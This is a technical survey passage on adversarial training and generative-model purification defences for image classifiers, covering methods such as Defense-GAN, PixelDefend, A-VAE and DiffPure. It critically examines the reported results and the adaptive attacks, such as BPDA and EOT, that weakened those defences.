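Dual training takes a lot of compute. For each image, an ordinary update takes one forward and backward pass through the classifier, pixel training with five attack steps takes six, and dual training takes twelve. The latent attack steps must also pass through StyleGAN, which is itself a large network. Before dual training can start, someone has to train the StyleGAN and search for a latent code for each of the 69,480 training images.

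### Fog, snow and other attacks absent from training

Lin and colleagues then tested their networks on attacks from the suite of Kang and colleagues, which optimise synthetic weather, warping and other changes to fool the classifier. They left out the most extreme strengths. They tested first on the StyleGAN reconstructions and then on the original photographs, which were not in the training data. The table compares pixel training with dual training, again in per cent.

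| Attack | Pixel, reconstructions | Dual, reconstructions | Pixel, photographs | Dual, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.31 | 77.96 | 71.08 | 74.72 |
| Pixel PGD | 38.88 | 37.86 | 37.32 | 34.63 |
| Fog | 19.76 | 31.78 | 23.28 | 36.25 |
| Snow | 46.39 | 51.19 | 45.88 | 50.56 |
| Elastic | 50.32 | 56.09 | 46.72 | 54.14 |
| Gabor | 50.43 | 51.61 | 46.17 | 45.39 |
| JPEG | 10.23 | 14.31 | 9.00 | 13.29 |
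| L2 | 41.98 | 51.36 | 39.72 | 48.42 |

Dual training improves accuracy under every unseen attack on the reconstructions, and under all but Gabor noise on the photographs. The largest gain is 12 to 13 points, against fog. The dual network still misclassifies about two thirds of the foggy images and more than 85% of the images under the JPEG attack.

On photographs, dual training does worse than pixel training under two attacks. The gap is 0.8 points under Gabor noise, about what one would expect from chance with 7,200 test images, and 2.7 points under pixel PGD, which is too large for that explanation. Neither calculation allows for differences between training runs, which can be considerable. A referee for NeurIPS, where Lin and colleagues published the work, complained that the paper gives no indication of statistical significance.

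Lin and colleagues also report an attack limited in L1, the sum of all pixel changes, but those figures are best ignored. For all four defended networks, the accuracies on reconstructions and on photographs are identical to two decimal places (29.68% for the dual network). No other attack gives a defended network the same accuracy in both tests. One set of L1 results was probably copied over the other by mistake. The same figures appear in both the preprint and the published paper.

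### How much the latent term contributes

A network trained on two kinds of attack might cope better with a third simply because it has seen more variety. In the published reviews of the paper by Lin and colleagues, a referee noted that the experiment cannot separate this explanation from the one based on the manifold. The referee suggested combining pixel attacks with rotations and shifts, or with several norms, and checking whether the gain was just as large. The published paper does not include this comparison.

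Latent training alone gave 22.39% accuracy under fog, compared with 0.03% for the ordinary network and 19.76% for the pixel-trained one. The latent term must therefore help against fog even without the pixel term. Against Gabor noise, latent training alone gave only 5.19%, so nearly all of the dual network's 51.61% accuracy comes from the pixel term.

A second comparison uses TRADES, the variant of adversarial training that penalises the difference between the network's outputs for the clean and the attacked image. Lin and colleagues added a latent version of that penalty:

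$$L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \beta \max_{d} L\big(f(x_i), f(x_i + d)\big) + \beta \max_{u} L\big(f(x_i), f(g(w_i + u))\big),$$

where $x_i = g(w_i)$. Here too the latent term raised accuracy under fog by 12.5 points (from 18.14% to 30.64%) and under the L2 attack by 8.7. It lowered accuracy slightly under snow and Gabor noise, and by 3.5 points under pixel PGD. The gains against fog and L2 noise therefore appear with two different training methods, while the gain against snow appears with only one.

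That leaves open whether the manifold is responsible. Fog covers an image in smooth, large-scale changes of brightness, and a generator could plausibly produce something similar by changing a latent code. The benefit of latent training against L2 noise is harder to explain this way, because L2 noise is an additive attack like the one used for the pixel term. More variety in training would explain that result just as well.

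Reviewers of Lin and colleagues' paper also questioned how useful the method is in practice. One referee thought the advantage over pixel training was much less clear on photographs. The published figures only partly support this, since the gains against fog, elastic warps and JPEG changes are slightly larger on photographs than on reconstructions. The same referee had a stronger objection, that all the networks learned from StyleGAN reconstructions, while anyone who has photographs can run ordinary adversarial training on them directly. A useful comparison would set dual training on reconstructions against pixel training on the original photographs.

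The conference's meta-reviewer for Lin and colleagues' paper called the dataset an interesting idea but did not accept the claim that the defence works. This seems too harsh for the pixel and latent attacks, where the method closely resembles adversarial training that has held up elsewhere. Caution is reasonable for unseen attacks, because the evidence comes from one dataset with ten broad classes and nobody designed the attacks to defeat this defence.

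### Training on the worst of ten rotations

Adversarial training against rotations and shifts needs no generator, but gradient search often gets stuck on a mild setting. A grid search would find the bad settings, but trying all 775 settings in the grid on every training image would be far too slow, since each update would take several hundred times as long as usual.

Engstrom and colleagues compromise by drawing ten random combinations of angle and shift for each training image, running the network on all ten, and training on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, so training takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

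They combine this with a voting defence at inference time. The network classifies several copies of the input, each randomly rotated by up to 15 degrees and shifted by up to 5% of its size, and returns the most common answer. The idea is that a rotation chosen to fool the network usually stops working when another random rotation is added. An image an attacker has already rotated by 30 degrees can end up at 45, which may be why voting needs a network trained on rotated images.

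The table shows the effect on ImageNet accuracy, in per cent. "Grid" is the accuracy under the grid search, and the angle in the first column is the largest rotation used in training.

| Training | Unaltered | Grid | Unaltered, voting | Grid, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.96 | 31.42 | 73.19 | 40.21 |
| Random, 30 degrees | 65.96 | 32.90 | 72.44 | 44.46 |
| Random, 40 degrees | 66.19 | 33.86 | 71.46 | 46.98 |
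| Worst of ten, 30 degrees | 76.14 | 52.76 | 74.92 | 56.45 |
| Worst of ten, 40 degrees | 74.64 | 50.23 | 73.38 | 56.23 |

Engstrom and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 34% with random augmentation to 56%, but that figure combines the effects of training and voting. Most of the gain comes from the training, which raises accuracy under the grid to 52.76% without voting. With voting added to the randomly augmented network too, the difference between the two methods shrinks from 22 points to about 9.

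The randomly augmented networks also lose ten points of accuracy on unaltered images, whereas the worst-of-ten network loses nothing. This difference is odd because both methods draw from the same range of transformations. The random augmentation run may have gone badly for some other reason, in which case 34% is a low baseline.

On CIFAR-10, the two defences together raised accuracy under the grid from 2.8% to 81.5%, and the best defended network was slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the ordinary one (93.40% against 92.62%). But voting reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.62% to 80.37%, and the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under the grid from 26.02% to 18.80%.

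Kanbak and colleagues took a similar approach at about the same time, fine-tuning networks on the transformations that ManiFool found. Engstrom and colleagues judge it less effective than worst-of-ten training and attribute this to its gradient search. They expect that a better way of finding the worst rotation would improve their own results too, since ten random samples often miss it.

### Training within an LPIPS limit

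All the methods so far train on particular kinds of change. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, instead allow any change that a person would not notice, and use LPIPS to approximate which changes those are. They leave out the weights fitted to human judgements. Let $\phi(x)$ be the list of all the scaled activations of a network for image $x$. The attacker solves

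$$\max_{\tilde{x}} L\big(f(\tilde{x}), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

This is harder than ordinary PGD because the limit itself depends on a neural network. Taking the sign of the gradient no longer gives the best step. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ with respect to the pixels, the best small step is in the direction

$$(J^\top J)^{-1} \nabla_x L.$$

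Suppose an image has two pixels, the loss responds equally to both, and the activations respond ten times as strongly to the second pixel as to the first. The best step then moves the first pixel 100 times as far as the second, because moving the first pixel barely changes the LPIPS distance. ManiFool uses the same kind of correction for angles and shifts. With thousands of pixels, the matrix is too large to invert, so Laidlaw and colleagues approximate the solution.

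Their stronger attack avoids the matrix altogether. It drops the strict limit and subtracts a penalty from the loss,

$$L\big(f(\tilde{x}), y\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; \|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 - \epsilon\big),$$

which is zero while the image is within the limit and grows steadily once it is outside. The attack adjusts $\lambda$ as it goes so that the final image ends up within the limit. A faster version of this attack supplies the images for perceptual adversarial training.

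Tests on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, used five attacks that were not part of perceptual training: L-infinity noise, L2 noise, JPEG changes, the warps of stAdv and the recolouring of ReColorAdv. An image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five. Perceptual training reached 32.5% accuracy, compared with 12.3% for training on L2 noise and 0.5% for training on L-infinity noise.

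A network trained in one set of conditions coped with five others, more than doubling the previous best. But the choice of attacks somewhat favours the method. Laidlaw and colleagues themselves describe pixel noise and small warps as lying almost entirely within the set of invisible changes. The attacks were new to the network, but most of the images they produced were of a kind that the LPIPS limit already allowed. A sticker placed on an object, a 30-degree rotation and a red car turned green are outside the set of invisible changes, because people notice them immediately.

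The perceptual attack is also much harder to defend against than the five other attacks. It reduced the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, and it fooled networks on images where both L2 noise and stAdv failed. The method defends fairly well against several narrow attacks but does not solve the broad problem it was designed for.

How well the method meets its stated goal depends on whether LPIPS measures what people notice. Laidlaw and colleagues asked crowd workers about seven kinds of perturbation at several strengths and found that LPIPS correlated well with their judgements, but Fazlija and colleagues found that measures of this type rarely correlated above 0.3 with human ratings. The crowd workers mostly judged fairly small changes, where a larger change is easier to see, while Fazlija and colleagues used recoloured and regenerated photographs, where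 a large change can look natural. LPIPS therefore seems a reasonable limit for small perturbations but a poor guide for attacks that use colour maps or diffusion models.

If the classifier's own activations define the distance, as in one version of the method, every training update changes the set of allowed images as well as the classifier. Using a separate, fixed network avoids this, but requires running that network at each step of the attack.

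### Learning the allowed changes from pairs of images

Some visible changes to an image have no formula. For example, the same room looks different in the morning and at night, and no short list of parameters describes how the shadows move. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of images in which $\tilde{x}$ is an altered version of $x$.

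They train a generator $g(z, x)$ that takes the original image together with a latent code, and define the allowed set as

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}.$$

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, which compresses each pair of original and altered images into a code and learns to rebuild the altered image from that code and the original. Unlike the code in a latent attack on StyleGAN, this code describes only the change, while the content comes from the original image $x$. If the training pairs differ only in lighting, changing the code should alter the lighting but not the furniture in the scene.

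A learned set might leave out real changes or include unreal ones, so Wong and Kolter propose two tests. The first looks for the image in $S(x)$ that is closest to the real altered image:

$$\min_{\|z\| \le \epsilon} d\big(g(z, x), \tilde{x}\big).$$

A small distance means the set contains something close to the real altered image. But a set containing every possible image would pass this test perfectly, so the second test draws codes at random and checks how likely the real altered image is under the results. A set full of irrelevant images scores badly. Wong and Kolter prove that training this kind of autoencoder well enough guarantees both properties, though they note that real autoencoders may not reach the limits at which the errors vanish.

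They report both as errors, for three datasets:

| Changes | Closest image in the set | Average random image |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations, shifts and skews of MNIST digits | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Common corruptions of CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 0.029 |
| Lighting of real scenes | 0.006 | 0.049 |

The generator has the most difficulty with the digits, even though a formula with a few parameters could describe their changes exactly. One probable reason is that a small error in an angle moves a sharp black-and-white edge, which changes many pixels completely. There is little reason to replace a formula with a learned set when a formula exists.

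Once the set exists, the defender runs ordinary adversarial training on it, taking PGD steps on the code. Wong and Kolter report that this made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust to worst-case corruptions and more accurate on corrupted images, including types of corruption absent from the training pairs. For lighting changes, they trained networks that label each region of a scene.

The main difficulty is collecting paired data. Synthetic corruptions can provide any number of pairs, but real lighting changes require someone to photograph the same scene under different lights. Wong and Kolter mention two approaches that don't need pairs. One, by Gowal and colleagues, uses a StyleGAN to separate an image's content from its other properties, but this makes it hard to predict which changes the set will contain, whereas a defender using pairs decides this by choosing what to photograph.

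### Applying several transformations in sequence

An attacker can change an image's hue, brightness and angle together, and the order of the changes affects the result. Adding 0.2 to a pixel value of 0.9 raises it to the maximum of 1, and multiplying by 0.8 then gives 0.8. Multiplying first gives 0.72, and adding 0.2 then gives 0.92. Five transformations have 120 possible orders.

*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) extends adversarial training to such combinations. Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, describe how a composite attack works with hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Each transformation $A_k$ has one setting $\delta_k$ and an allowed interval $\epsilon_k$, and the attack improves the setting with PGD-style steps:

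$$\delta_k^{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{\epsilon_k}\Big(\delta_k^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_k} L(f(A_k(x; \delta_k^t)), y)\big)\Big).$$

The output of one transformation becomes the input of the next. The order is fixed in the simple version of the attack. The "scheduled" version also optimizes the order, which makes the attack more successful.

If each transformation gets as many gradient steps as an ordinary PGD attack, combining five takes about five times as much computation, plus any search over their order. The rotation step may also have the problem that Engstrom and colleagues found, since it uses gradients to choose an angle. A network trained on composite attacks could then look robust to rotation only because the attack seldom finds the worst angles, so it would be sensible to also test the network with a grid search over angles.

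Sun and colleagues search automatically for network designs that withstand many types of attack, instead of relying only on how a given design is trained. Their method also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate design has to be tested against every attack. They reduce this by checking which attacks give similar results and dropping the duplicates. The same check could help a defender decide which attacks to include in training.

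### Changes outside the trained set

All of these methods widen the set of changes a network is trained on, and they can fail just outside that set. In the rotation experiments, for example, a CIFAR-10 network trained on rotated images with black corners lost about 19 points of accuracy under the grid search when the corners held a mirror image instead. Engstrom and colleagues had to notice this gap before they could close it, which they did easily by alternating between the two kinds of corner in training. The network then kept 57.0% accuracy with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones, close to the best figure for each.

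According to Laidlaw and colleagues, a network trained against several kinds of attack is generally less robust to each of them than a network trained against that attack alone. Each added attack also lengthens training. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), the defender continues training an existing network as new attacks appear.

Training on pixel noise still gives little protection against other kinds of attack. In the 2025 and 2026 studies by Fazlija and colleagues and by Pan and colleagues, recoloured and diffusion-based images often fooled networks trained that way. Neither study included a network trained on latent codes, LPIPS-bounded changes or composite transformations. Diffusion attacks would be a demanding test for such networks, because they can make large, coordinated changes that a StyleGAN budget of 0.02 or a tight LPIPS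 limit was not meant to cover.

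## Projecting an image onto the manifold before classifying it

A projection defence replaces each input with a similar image from a generative model and classifies the replacement. If adversarial noise pushes an image off the data manifold, moving the image back should remove the noise. Unlike adversarial training, this defence doesn't change the classifier, so the defender can keep an existing one. The defender also doesn't have to guess which attack is coming.

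### Defense-GAN and PixelDefend

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) searches for the latent code whose image is closest to the input in L2 distance, much as Lin and colleagues do before an attack, and gives that image to the classifier. The search takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random codes and keeps the closest result. More starting codes improved accuracy a lot. More steps improved accuracy on clean images, but under attack accuracy eventually fell again because the search began to reproduce the noise as well.

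On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced one undefended classifier's accuracy from 99.7% to 21.7%. With Defense-GAN in front of it, the same classifier was 98.8% accurate under the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, its accuracy under the attack was 87.9% with the defence and 10.2% without it. Samangouei and colleagues also use the distance between the input and its projection to detect attacks, since an attacked image should lie further from the generator's range than a clean one.

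*PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) uses PixelCNN, a generative model with no latent code. For each pixel in turn, PixelCNN predicts how likely each of the 256 possible values is, given the pixels before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the actual values gives a probability for the whole image. Attacked CIFAR-10 images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than clean ones. Random noise of the same size also lowered the probability but reduced accuracy much less, so the classifier does not necessarily get an improbable image wrong.

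PixelDefend then looks for the most probable image near the input:

$$\max_{x^*} \; p(x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\text{defend}}.$$

Solving this exactly would take far too long, so PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and gives each the most probable value within the limit. For example, if a pixel has the value 120 and the limit is 16, PixelDefend chooses a value between 104 and 136. The limit has to be larger than the attacker's budget but small enough to preserve the content. Song and colleagues reported that the method raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack they tried.

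### Attacks that are already in the generator's range

An on-manifold attack produces an image $G(z+u)$, which is already in the generator's range. An exact projection therefore returns it unchanged, and the classifier receives the same image it would have received without the defence. A more accurate search for the closest code only brings the projected image closer to the attacker's.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, searched for codes from which Defense-GAN's MNIST generator would produce images that stayed close to a given digit but fooled the classifier. They found one for every digit. The average change had an L2 length of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier. Even against a perfect projection, an attacker would therefore have needed changes only about 46% larger.

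But these images did not fool the real Defense-GAN, because its projection was poor. The search seldom recovers the attacker's exact code, so the classifier receives a slightly different digit and often classifies it correctly.

### Misleading gradients

The attacker can also run PGD on the whole system, including the projection. This requires backpropagating through hundreds of search steps, and the resulting gradient may be close to zero, enormous or wrong. Athalye and colleagues call this an obfuscated gradient. Randomness in the defence can also cause it, as can rounding and other operations without a useful derivative. The attack then fails even though adversarial examples exist, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

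Athalye and colleagues list several signs of the problem:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM does more harm than an iterative one such as PGD.
- An attacker who knows less about the system does better than one who knows everything.
- An attack fails on some images even with an unlimited budget.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

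The published results for Defense-GAN show the second sign. The classifier that kept 98.8% accuracy did so against an attacker with full knowledge of the system. Against an attacker who knew neither the classifier nor the defence and ran FGSM on a substitute network, its accuracy was only 93.1% or 91.4%, depending on the substitute. Three other classifiers showed the same pattern.

To get a usable gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real projection $g$ forwards but pretend on the way back that it returned its input unchanged. Since $g(x)$ is close to $x$, its derivative should be roughly that of the identity function, which gives

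$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_{x'} f(x') \big|_{x' = g(x)}.$$

This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each step is slightly off, but the errors tend to average out over many steps. If the defence is randomised, the attacker also averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).

The BPDA attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier behind PixelDefend to 9% accuracy, whereas the PixelDefend paper had claimed 46% for the same perturbation budget. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier did not make it more robust. Defense-GAN did better, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partly.

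These are adaptive attacks, meaning the attacker designs them with full knowledge of the defence. Surviving PGD is weak evidence that a defence is robust unless someone has checked that PGD could work against it.

### How a latent search broke Defense-GAN

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) completed the attack on Defense-GAN in *The Robust Manifold Defense*. Like Athalye and colleagues, they look for a code whose image is close to the original digit and fools the classifier. They also require the classifier to stay wrong when they add a little random noise to that image, because Defense-GAN's imperfect search returns a nearby image instead of the attacker's exact one.

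This reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the MNIST test set to 3% when the projection used the long search from Athalye and colleagues, and to 5% when it used the original paper's short search, whose results vary more from run to run.

The budget was large, with an L2 length of about 4.0 compared with the 1.5 that Jalal and colleagues allow when they train their own classifier, and perturbations of that size may have changed the true class of some digits. But BPDA had left accuracy at 55% with the same budget, so the latent search was clearly the stronger attack.

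### Training on pairs of generated images

Jalal and colleagues then put a version of their attack inside adversarial training. The attacker no longer starts from a training image. It looks for two codes whose images are close together but receive very different answers, and the defender trains the classifier to answer them alike:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mu \max_{\|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(G(z)), f_\theta(G(z'))\big) \; + \; (1-\mu) \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big).$$

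The second term is the ordinary training loss, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two terms. The distance limit follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose every real image is within $\eta$ of the generator's range and the attacker moves an image by at most $\epsilon$. The attacked image is then within $\eta + \epsilon$ of the range, so the projections of the two images are at most $\eta + \epsilon + (\eta + \epsilon)$ apart.

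If the classifier assigns the same label to both images in every such pair, no attack within the budget can change the label it assigns after projection. This argument does not apply to a classifier that receives images without projection, because it may classify an image and its projection differently.

In the MNIST experiment, Jalal and colleagues started from a PGD-trained network and alternated between one update on 50 such pairs and five epochs of ordinary adversarial training, repeating this cycle about ten times. The table shows percentage accuracy under 100 steps of PGD.

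| L2 budget | PGD training | TRADES | With generated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.87 | 91.82 | 96.25 |
| 2.5 | 75.90 | 68.86 | 95.16 |

The second row is suspicious. All three networks were trained with a budget of 1.5. When the budget was raised to 2.5, the first two networks lost 14 and 23 points, but the third lost only one. The small drop could reflect real robustness, but it also resembles the last sign on Athalye and colleagues' list. The published comparison uses only PGD, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A gradient-free attack would help.

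Another difficulty is that two similar images may really belong to different classes. On face photographs, the pairs the attack found often had features of both sexes, and training mostly made the classifier less confident about them. Lower confidence is sensible for a face on the boundary, but strictly requiring the same answer for both images would be wrong when a small change turns a 5 into a 6.

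### A face defence that samples instead of searching

Zhou and colleagues tried to build a projection that also handles on-manifold attacks. Their A-VAE is a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose encoder turns an image into a distribution of codes instead of a single code. It processes a face of 128 by 128 pixels in five steps:

1. Shrink the face to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Encode the small picture.
3. Sample 1,000 codes from the encoder's distribution and pull any unusual ones back towards the centre of the prior, the normal distribution from which codes are supposed to come.
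4. Decode every code into a full-sized face.
5. Give the face recognition network whichever output has the smallest L2 distance from the original input.

Shrinking the image alone removes a lot of noise. For example, averaging blocks of 16 pixels reduces random changes of +8 and −8 (on the 0-to-255 scale) to about 2. An attacker who knows this can change all the pixels in a block by the same amount, so that averaging doesn't reduce the change.

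With less shrinking, the A-VAE reproduced clean faces better but also kept more of the adversarial noise. At 16 by 16 pixels, it seemed to ignore the input and generate an unrelated face.

Step 3 is strict. The rule is that

$$D_{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(z, \sigma^2 I) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big) \le 0.03,$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. Whatever the value of $\sigma$, this keeps the typical size of the code's numbers below 0.25, while numbers drawn from the prior have a typical size of 1.

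### The two terms of the variational bound

Zhou and colleagues justify the design with the bound that VAEs normally maximise in training:

$$\log p(x) \ge -D_{KL}\big(q(z|x) \,\|\, p(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big].$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution of codes for the image $x$, and $p(z)$ is the prior. The first term falls when the codes are unusual under the prior, and the second falls when the decoder cannot rebuild $x$ from them.

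An off-manifold attack lowers the second term because the decoder cannot reproduce its noise. The decoder can reproduce an on-manifold attack, but Zhou and colleagues assume that such an attack lowers the first term by moving the code to an improbable region. In either case the image becomes less probable under the model, so moving it to a more probable region should undo the attack.

The assumption about on-manifold attacks is the weak point, because a code can fool a classifier without being unusual. Stutz and colleagues, for example, kept every number in their attacked codes between −2 and 2, where most ordinary codes lie. An attack could even move a code towards the centre of the prior, which would raise the first term.

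The bound also only loosely describes the finished system. A VAE normally learns to match its input pixel by pixel, and Zhou and colleagues saw that this would teach the decoder to copy adversarial noise. They dropped the pixel-matching objective and relied on an extra network that scores how realistic an image is, as in a VAE-GAN.

### Results on pairs of faces

The test uses 6,000 pairs of photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). Half the pairs show the same person, and the attacker tries to prevent a match. The other half show different people, and the attacker tries to cause a false match. A grey-box attacker knows the recognition network but not the defence, and a white-box attacker knows both. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, with pixel budgets on the 0-to-255 scale.

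| Attack | No defence | A-VAE, same person | A-VAE, different people | A-VAE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 92.7 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| FGSM 8, grey-box | 24.5 | 63.7 | 86.3 | 75.3 |
| PGD 8, grey-box | 0.3 | 69.7 | 96.0 | 82.8 |
| FGSM 8, white-box | 24.5 | 46.8 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| PGD 8, white-box | 0.3 | 55.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 |
| On-manifold | 32.1 | 64.4 | 68.7 | 66.7 |

The defence lowers average accuracy on clean photographs by only three points, but the entire drop comes from wrongly rejecting people who should match. The system rejects 7.3% of them, compared with 0.8% without the defence.

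The A-VAE did better than every rival under the grey-box PGD attack. Quilting, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean ones, came closest at 72.5%. The A-VAE's accuracy fell by 25 points when the attacker also knew about the defence. Zhou and colleagues take this moderate drop as evidence that their method does not rely entirely on misleading gradients. It could equally mean that the attacker used that knowledge poorly.

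In the white-box test, one step of FGSM lowered accuracy more than PGD did (to 55.2%, against 57.3%), which is the first sign on the list. The difference comes entirely from pairs of the same person, where accuracy was 46.8% under FGSM and 55.7% under PGD. FGSM also did more harm in the grey-box test, but that is weaker evidence, because there the attacker makes the images against the undefended network, and one-step attacks sometimes transfer to other systems better than iterative ones.

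The white-box evaluation has other gaps. The attack uses BPDA. The A-VAE draws 1,000 random codes for every face, but Zhou and colleagues mention averaging over randomness only for a rival defence. The white-box table also omits the Carlini-Wagner attack, which was the most effective against the A-VAE in the grey-box test (61.0%).

### An on-manifold attack that skips the defence

For the on-manifold attack, Zhou and colleagues encode a face and take five gradient steps on its code:

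$$z^{t+1} = z^t + 20 \, \nabla_z J\big(F(\mathrm{Dec}(z^t)), y\big).$$

$\mathrm{Dec}$ is the decoder, $F$ is the recognition network, and $J$ is a loss based on how similar two faces are according to $F$. Nothing limits how far the code can move.

The gradient passes only through the decoder and the recognition network, leaving out the shrinking, the second encoding, the sampling and the choice of the nearest output. As described, Zhou and colleagues attack the undefended network and then pass the results through the defence. The 66.7% is therefore an upper limit on the A-VAE's score against an attacker who included the omitted steps. Defense-GAN also withstood on-manifold images made without accounting for its search, but fell to 3% when Jalal and colleagues accounted for it.

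The best competing method, a network trained with feature denoising, averaged 57.0%. The A-VAE's average is higher only because it does much better on pairs of the same person. On pairs of different people, it reached 68.7%, while feature denoising and ordinary adversarial training both reached 86.7%. Errors on these pairs are false matches, which are probably the more serious mistake for a system that controls access to a building.

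Some of the published averages are also wrong or calculated differently. The undefended network scored 8.0% on one half of the pairs and 45.1% on the other, which gives a mean of 26.6%, not the reported 32.1%. For adversarial training, the mean is 55.2%, against a reported 53.7%. The A-VAE's average is consistent with its scores on the two halves.

### Purifying an image with a diffusion model

Diffusion models produce better images than the GANs and VAEs of these earlier defences, and they come with a natural way to clean an image. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, call their method DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the attacked image $x_a$,

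$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\, x_a + \sqrt{1 - \alpha(t^*)}\; \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $t^*$ sets the amount, and then lets the diffusion model remove it. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. On pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, that is about five times the usual adversarial budget of 8/255. The adversarial pattern is supposed to drown in the noise, and the model, which has learned only from clean images, should not put it back.

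Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images grow more alike as the noise increases. But noise also destroys the content, so $t^*$ must be large enough to hide the attack and small enough to leave the object recognisable.

A comparison on face photographs shows why faithful reconstruction is a problem. The classifier detects eyeglasses, and the attack combines BPDA and EOT with a pixel budget of 16/255. Accuracies are in per cent.

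| Purifier | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 99.43 | 0.00 |
| GAN, code found by search | 97.76 | 10.80 |
| GAN, encoder followed by search | 99.37 | 26.37 |
| GAN, encoder only | 93.95 | 75.00 |
| Diffusion, $t^* = 0.5$ | 93.77 | 90.63 |

The three purifiers with the best clean accuracy are the three that fail under attack. A purifier that reproduces its input closely also reproduces the attack, as Samangouei et al. and Zhou et al. had noticed in their own systems.

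On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack with the usual L-infinity budget, five points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. Nie and colleagues measured this on 512 images because the attack was so slow.

Randomness seemed to be essential. A version that removed the noise deterministically had similar accuracy on clean images but only 39.86% accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues suggest that randomness makes the system more robust. But randomness also makes the system harder to attack properly, which can make it look more robust than it is.

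### Later tests of diffusion purification

An attack on DiffPure has to send gradients through dozens of noise-removal steps. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name described earlier, lists vanishing or exploding gradients, heavy memory use and randomness as obstacles. Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem by solving a second equation that recovers the gradient without storing the steps. Most other purification papers had used BPDA. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned whether BPDA and AutoAttack were the right tests and compared them with PGD run on the full gradient.

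*ADBM* (2024) computes the gradient of the whole process by storing a few intermediate states and recalculating the others. With many PGD steps and heavy averaging over the randomness, this attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 45.83%, 25 points below the original figure. The PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues achieved about the same accuracy in 2017 under a weaker attack, while the best adversarially trained model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%.

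The stronger attack also nearly removed the advantage of randomness. With 100 noise-removal steps, accuracy under attack was 45.83% with random sampling and 41.21% with a deterministic sampler, a gap of less than five points. Nie and colleagues had found a gap of 31 points, much of which probably arose because the original attack was too weak.

Researchers now broadly accept that the early figures were too high. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites the lower estimate and adds that researchers still disagree about how to treat randomness properly. According to *FlowPure* (2025), studies have often overestimated the robustness of diffusion purifiers, and the strongest adaptive attack at the time was DiffHammer, which looks for the random paths through the purifier that are easiest to exploit.

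The dispute about randomness matters in practice when a system allows repeated attempts. Suppose an image still fools the classifier in 10% of runs after purification. The defence is 90% accurate on that image in a single run, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a much lower estimated worst-case robustness of 14.1%, or nine of 64 images that the system classified correctly before the attack. The attack computed the gradient through an entire diffusion purifier, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 PGD steps. With so few images, the true figure could plausibly be between 8% and 25%. It also isn't directly comparable with the 45.83%, because that figure counts images that the system gets wrong without an attack.

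Such tests are small partly because the attacks take so much computation. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* ran on two A100 processors for two days. An earlier attempt, which trained another network to imitate the purifier and took gradients from that network, used about 2,000 hours of processor time. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence is not more robust just because attacks on it are slow, but slow attacks do mean that fewer people check the claims made for it.

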